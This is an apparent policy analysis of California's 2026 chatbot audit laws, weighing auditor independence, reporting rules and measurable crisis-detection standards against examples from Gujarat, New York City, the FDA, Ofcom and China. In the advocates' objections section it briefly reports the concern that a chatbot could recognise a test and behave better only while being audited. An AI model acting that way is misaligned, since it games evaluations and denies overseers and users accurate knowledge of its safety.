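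AB 1405 has its own independence rules for auditors who register with the state. An auditor must not evaluate its own work or have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Nobody conducting an audit may negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. The auditor can't assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the operator in the previous 12 months.

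These rules are stricter in some respects than those they replace, but under AB 1405 the auditor no longer risks a perjury charge for signing a false statement that the audit followed the act's requirements. The act also does not explicitly ban payment that depends on the result. A fee that doubled for a favourable report would probably count as an interest that impairs objectivity, but the state would have to argue this.

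AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the limits of the audit, including any "material gaps in the evidence", which could be very useful for crisis detection. If nobody has ever read a sample of an operator's unflagged conversations, an auditor who took this requirement seriously would have to say that nobody knows how many users the detector misses.

AB 1405's independence rules may not cover the first audits under SB 1119, because the rules bind registered auditors and there may be none yet. The state has until January 1, 2029 to open its registry of auditors, and auditors don't have to register before conducting an audit until that day. SB 1119's first audits are due by the same day, so operators with existing chatbots will have to complete them earlier, probably in 2028. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that applies doesn't define independence.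 The state could largely fix this by opening the registry early.

### Who reads the report

The operator receives the full report. It must send the Attorney General a summary of the findings within 30 business days, and it may write that summary itself. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The operator must also publish a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, and must keep it confidential.

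Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release on the bill's passage, lists audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". That is accurate only in the sense that the Attorney General receives a summary of the findings. Suppose an auditor writes that the operator tested its detector on 40 true cases, all in English. The operator could summarise this as confirmation that it tests crisis detection before each release. Both statements would be true, but the summary would omit why the evidence is weak and give the Attorney General little reason to ask for the full report.

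Earlier drafts of the bill would have required more disclosure. The version that Tosney analysed in July 2026 required annual audits, with full reports going to the Attorney General, who could share them with researchers under confidentiality agreements. It also required the Attorney General to write rules for the audits and publish a yearly report about them. Another draft, summarised by CalMatters, would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors. Auditors would then have had to judge how well the product worked, because the duty concerned its actual effects. The legislature removed this duty before the final vote.

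### Voluntary verification under SB 813

SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1405, creates a second kind of outside examiner. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must show its expertise and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. An organization may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest.

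No company has to hire one of these organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The 2025 version gave companies a strong reason to take part. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that that version granted civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

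Immunity could have ended a lawsuit like the Raines' as soon as the company produced its certificate. Under the enacted text, the company could show the court that a verifier had approved its crisis detection, but the family could reply that the verifier had never tested escalation.

SB 813 might produce the numerical standard that the chatbot laws lack. A verifier could propose to approve a detector only if the lower confidence limit on its sensitivity was above 90% and its false-alarm rate was below 1%. But other verifiers could propose easier tests, and operators could choose among the verifiers. The agency could prevent this by requiring the same minimum metrics from every verifier of crisis detection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes what appears to be an earlier version of the bill, in which the state would have published a standard based partly on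 "demonstrable outcomes", but the enacted text contains no such standard.

### Do auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them?

The best evidence on auditing comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the 473 plants in the trial kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

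Under the existing system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

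California's arrangement resembles the old Gujarat system, because the operator chooses and pays an auditor who may hope for more work in two years. AB 1405 bans the most obvious conflicts of interest but not this one. The state could instead collect a fee from each operator, use the bill's registry to assign an auditor at random, and have a second auditor repeat part of the work.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Gujarat's auditors reported a number that was subject to a legal limit, and a second measurement could show that it was false. An SB 1119 auditor, by contrast, reports on policies and controls, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether an operator "adhered to" its crisis protocol, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

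Better incentives would achieve more if the audit included a measured result that a second auditor could check. The first auditor could have clinicians label 1,000 test conversations, then report the detector's sensitivity. The second could have other clinicians relabel 100 of them, then resend the messages to the same version of the product. The two results would differ somewhat, because clinicians disagree and a chatbot's replies vary. But if the first auditor reported a sensitivity of 98% and the second measured 70%, the state would have good reason to investigate.

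### New York City's audits of hiring software

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check them for bias each year, post a summary of the results and give applicants a notice. For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

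The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers could not tell which, and they called this situation "null compliance".

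The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

An operator can't escape an audit under California's SB 1119 just by saying in its terms of use that children may not use the chatbot, because it must either determine users' ages or apply the main protections for children to everyone. According to Eichen and Leong, the state's proposed regulations don't accept self-declared ages or terms of service as sufficient proof. But if an operator posts no audit summary in 2029, outsiders may still be unable to tell whether it excludes children, earns less than $500 million or has broken the law. A public list of the operators that need an audit would solve this.

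The New York law also has no pass mark. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the employer can keep using the tool whatever the result. Publishing a bad figure may embarrass the employer. SB 1119 doesn't require a figure, so an operator's public summary might give parents nothing to compare with another company's.

### Regulators that judge performance

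Regulators elsewhere test or approve a system's performance. A performance standard for crisis detection could borrow from three examples, though none was designed for general-purpose chatbots.

#### The US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA reviews software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. It has authorised several apps that deliver a fixed programme of therapy, such as Rejoyn, which it cleared for depression in 2024. The agency had not authorised any mental-health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025. Most chatbots fall outside FDA review because their makers don't present them as treatment. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat children, unless it is an FDA-regulated device designed for that purpose.

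IDx-DR, software that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, is a closer model for crisis detection than therapy apps, which reviewers mainly assess on whether the treatment helps. Its maker paid for a trial in primary care clinics and set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. An independent centre supplied the reference labels. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in their 2018 paper on the trial. The FDA reviewed the evidence before the product went on sale, authorised it in 2018, and published a summary of its decision.

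A state could copy several parts of this for crisis detection. An operator would name the users and languages its detector covers, set minimum values for both sensitivity and specificity, and have people outside the company label the cases. The state would see the results before release.

The IDx-DR trial also shows why a standard should specify whether the best estimate or the whole confidence interval must exceed the threshold. The trial had 198 participants with the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%. The best estimate was above 85%, but the true value could have been below it. Requiring the whole interval to be above 85% would have taken about 1,100 participants with the disease at the same measured sensitivity.

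Nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease, and it was practical to examine everyone. Crises are far rarer in chatbot conversations, so a trial of crisis detection would have to use simulated conversations or real ones chosen because they were likely to involve a crisis.

#### Ofcom's accredited technology

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Accredited technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. The power doesn't cover suicidal expressions.

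In its December 2024 consultation on the standards, Ofcom proposed two possible routes to accreditation. Assessors would either examine only the developer's evidence of how the technology performs, or also have the technology tested independently. Even a law that explicitly refers to accuracy can therefore lead to only a review of documents, so a state that wanted independent tests of crisis detectors would have to require them.

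Assessors could accredit a detector separately from the services that use it. A small company could then buy an accredited crisis classifier instead of paying for its own validation study, which would weaken the argument for exempting small operators. But the accreditation would hold only for the languages, kinds of conversation and cut-off that the assessors had examined. An operator that raised the cut-off to avoid annoying users could miss many more people in crisis. Operators would still have to test whether the whole product sends referrals.

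#### China's security assessments

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to have a person take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when a user explicitly states an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm. Providers would have to complete a security assessment before launching a service, after a major technical change, and when the service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover how the service recognises users at high risk and how its emergency measures work.

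The provider would carry out or commission this assessment and submit it to the provincial authorities, so it is partly self-declaration. The draft set no detection rate. A threshold based on users is more sensible than SB 1119's threshold based on revenue, because the number of people in crisis depends on how many people use the product. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applied to an app with 1 million weekly users, about 1,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

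A separate Chinese technical standard for generative AI, published in 2024, sets pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer. Each sample needs at least 300 questions. The questions concern prohibited content, much of it political, so the results don't measure suicide detection. The design is still useful because it limits both kinds of error, and a standard for crisis detectors should likewise limit both missed cases and false alarms.

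The samples are rather small for such a standard. A model that refused 95% of 300 prohibited questions would pass, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 92% to 97%. China's example also shows that a government approval process that tests safety can enforce political censorship too. A US state could reduce that risk by limiting its test to a published definition of suicidal expressions and the response to them.

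### Objections from industry

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 1119's audits would be burdensome and ineffective, and that audits under European law had led to "a continuous loop of auditing". Tosney also reports that the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected that audits impose disproportionate costs on small companies. The legislature responded by requiring audits every two years instead of every year, which Oakland Privacy had also requested, although it wanted a stronger bill. The legislature also exempted smaller operators until 2032 and let one audit cover several comparable chatbots.

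The cost depends largely on what the audit includes. At the price Belli and colleagues estimate for simulated conversations, running 299 true cases would cost roughly $330. Clinicians and auditors would cost far more. Investigating complex incidents can also be expensive. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits for free, so METR depended on the company it was investigating for computing resources. A central fund like the one in Gujarat could cover such costs as well as auditors' fees.

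Auditors will also face costs. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports a Government Operations Agency estimate that running the programme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law is different and may cost less to run, but it allows the state to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 auditors split the full estimate equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. Fees that high could keep out universities and small specialist groups, which may know more about suicide than a large accounting firm does.

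TechNet's other main objection is that audits force companies to reveal sensitive technical information without necessarily making products safer than good internal testing would. The secrecy concern is reasonable, because someone who knew exactly how a detector worked could find ways around it. But SB 1119 already allows operators to control how auditors handle documents, and the state keeps any report it obtains confidential. An auditor could also publish a detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate without revealing its code or cut-off. TechNet may be right about the effectiveness of audits that only examine policies, but the results from Gujarat suggest that audits work better when auditors have to measure something and don't depend on the company for their next job.

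Companies also object to the pace of new duties. TechNet argued that legislators had no evidence on whether SB 243 was working, since operators would not file their first reports until July 2027. Waiting for those reports would not have helped much, because a count of referrals can't show how many users a chatbot misses. SB 1119's first audits come about 18 months after those reports are due. That gives operators much more time than Colorado's rules do, and in Colorado the Chamber's national counterpart asked for a year's notice.

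### Objections from advocates

Children's advocates objected that the duties were too weak for an audit to mean much. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), a letter on the bill as introduced, criticised the decision to count psychological harm only if it was "severe". The final act keeps that word. The limit matters less for crisis detection than for problems such as emotional dependence, because the act covers any reasonably foreseeable physical harm, which includes suicide and self-harm.

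The Institute also wanted operators to assess the risk that a model would recognise a test and behave better during it. The enacted text doesn't mention this risk. An auditor who only read the operator's records could easily miss it, since a model that behaved well only during tests would leave excellent records. Sending new messages through ordinary accounts would give the auditor a better chance of noticing. The letter also expresses doubt that risk assessment laws can do much more than ensure that companies carry out some assessment.

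Supporters of audits often compare them with financial audits. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said at a hearing on AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". The Chamber's representative replied that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both AB 1405 and SB 813, according to Xinhua.

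The Chamber's criticism is largely correct for crisis detection. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AB 1405 tells AI auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". No such standard yet specifies how many true cases a crisis test needs, who should label them or how many misses are acceptable, which is a good reason to write one before the first audits. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on AI standards that include engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts. Its deadline for publishing criteria for verifiers is a year before SB 1119's first audits are due, so a group that included suicide researchers could propose a test in time for auditors to use it.
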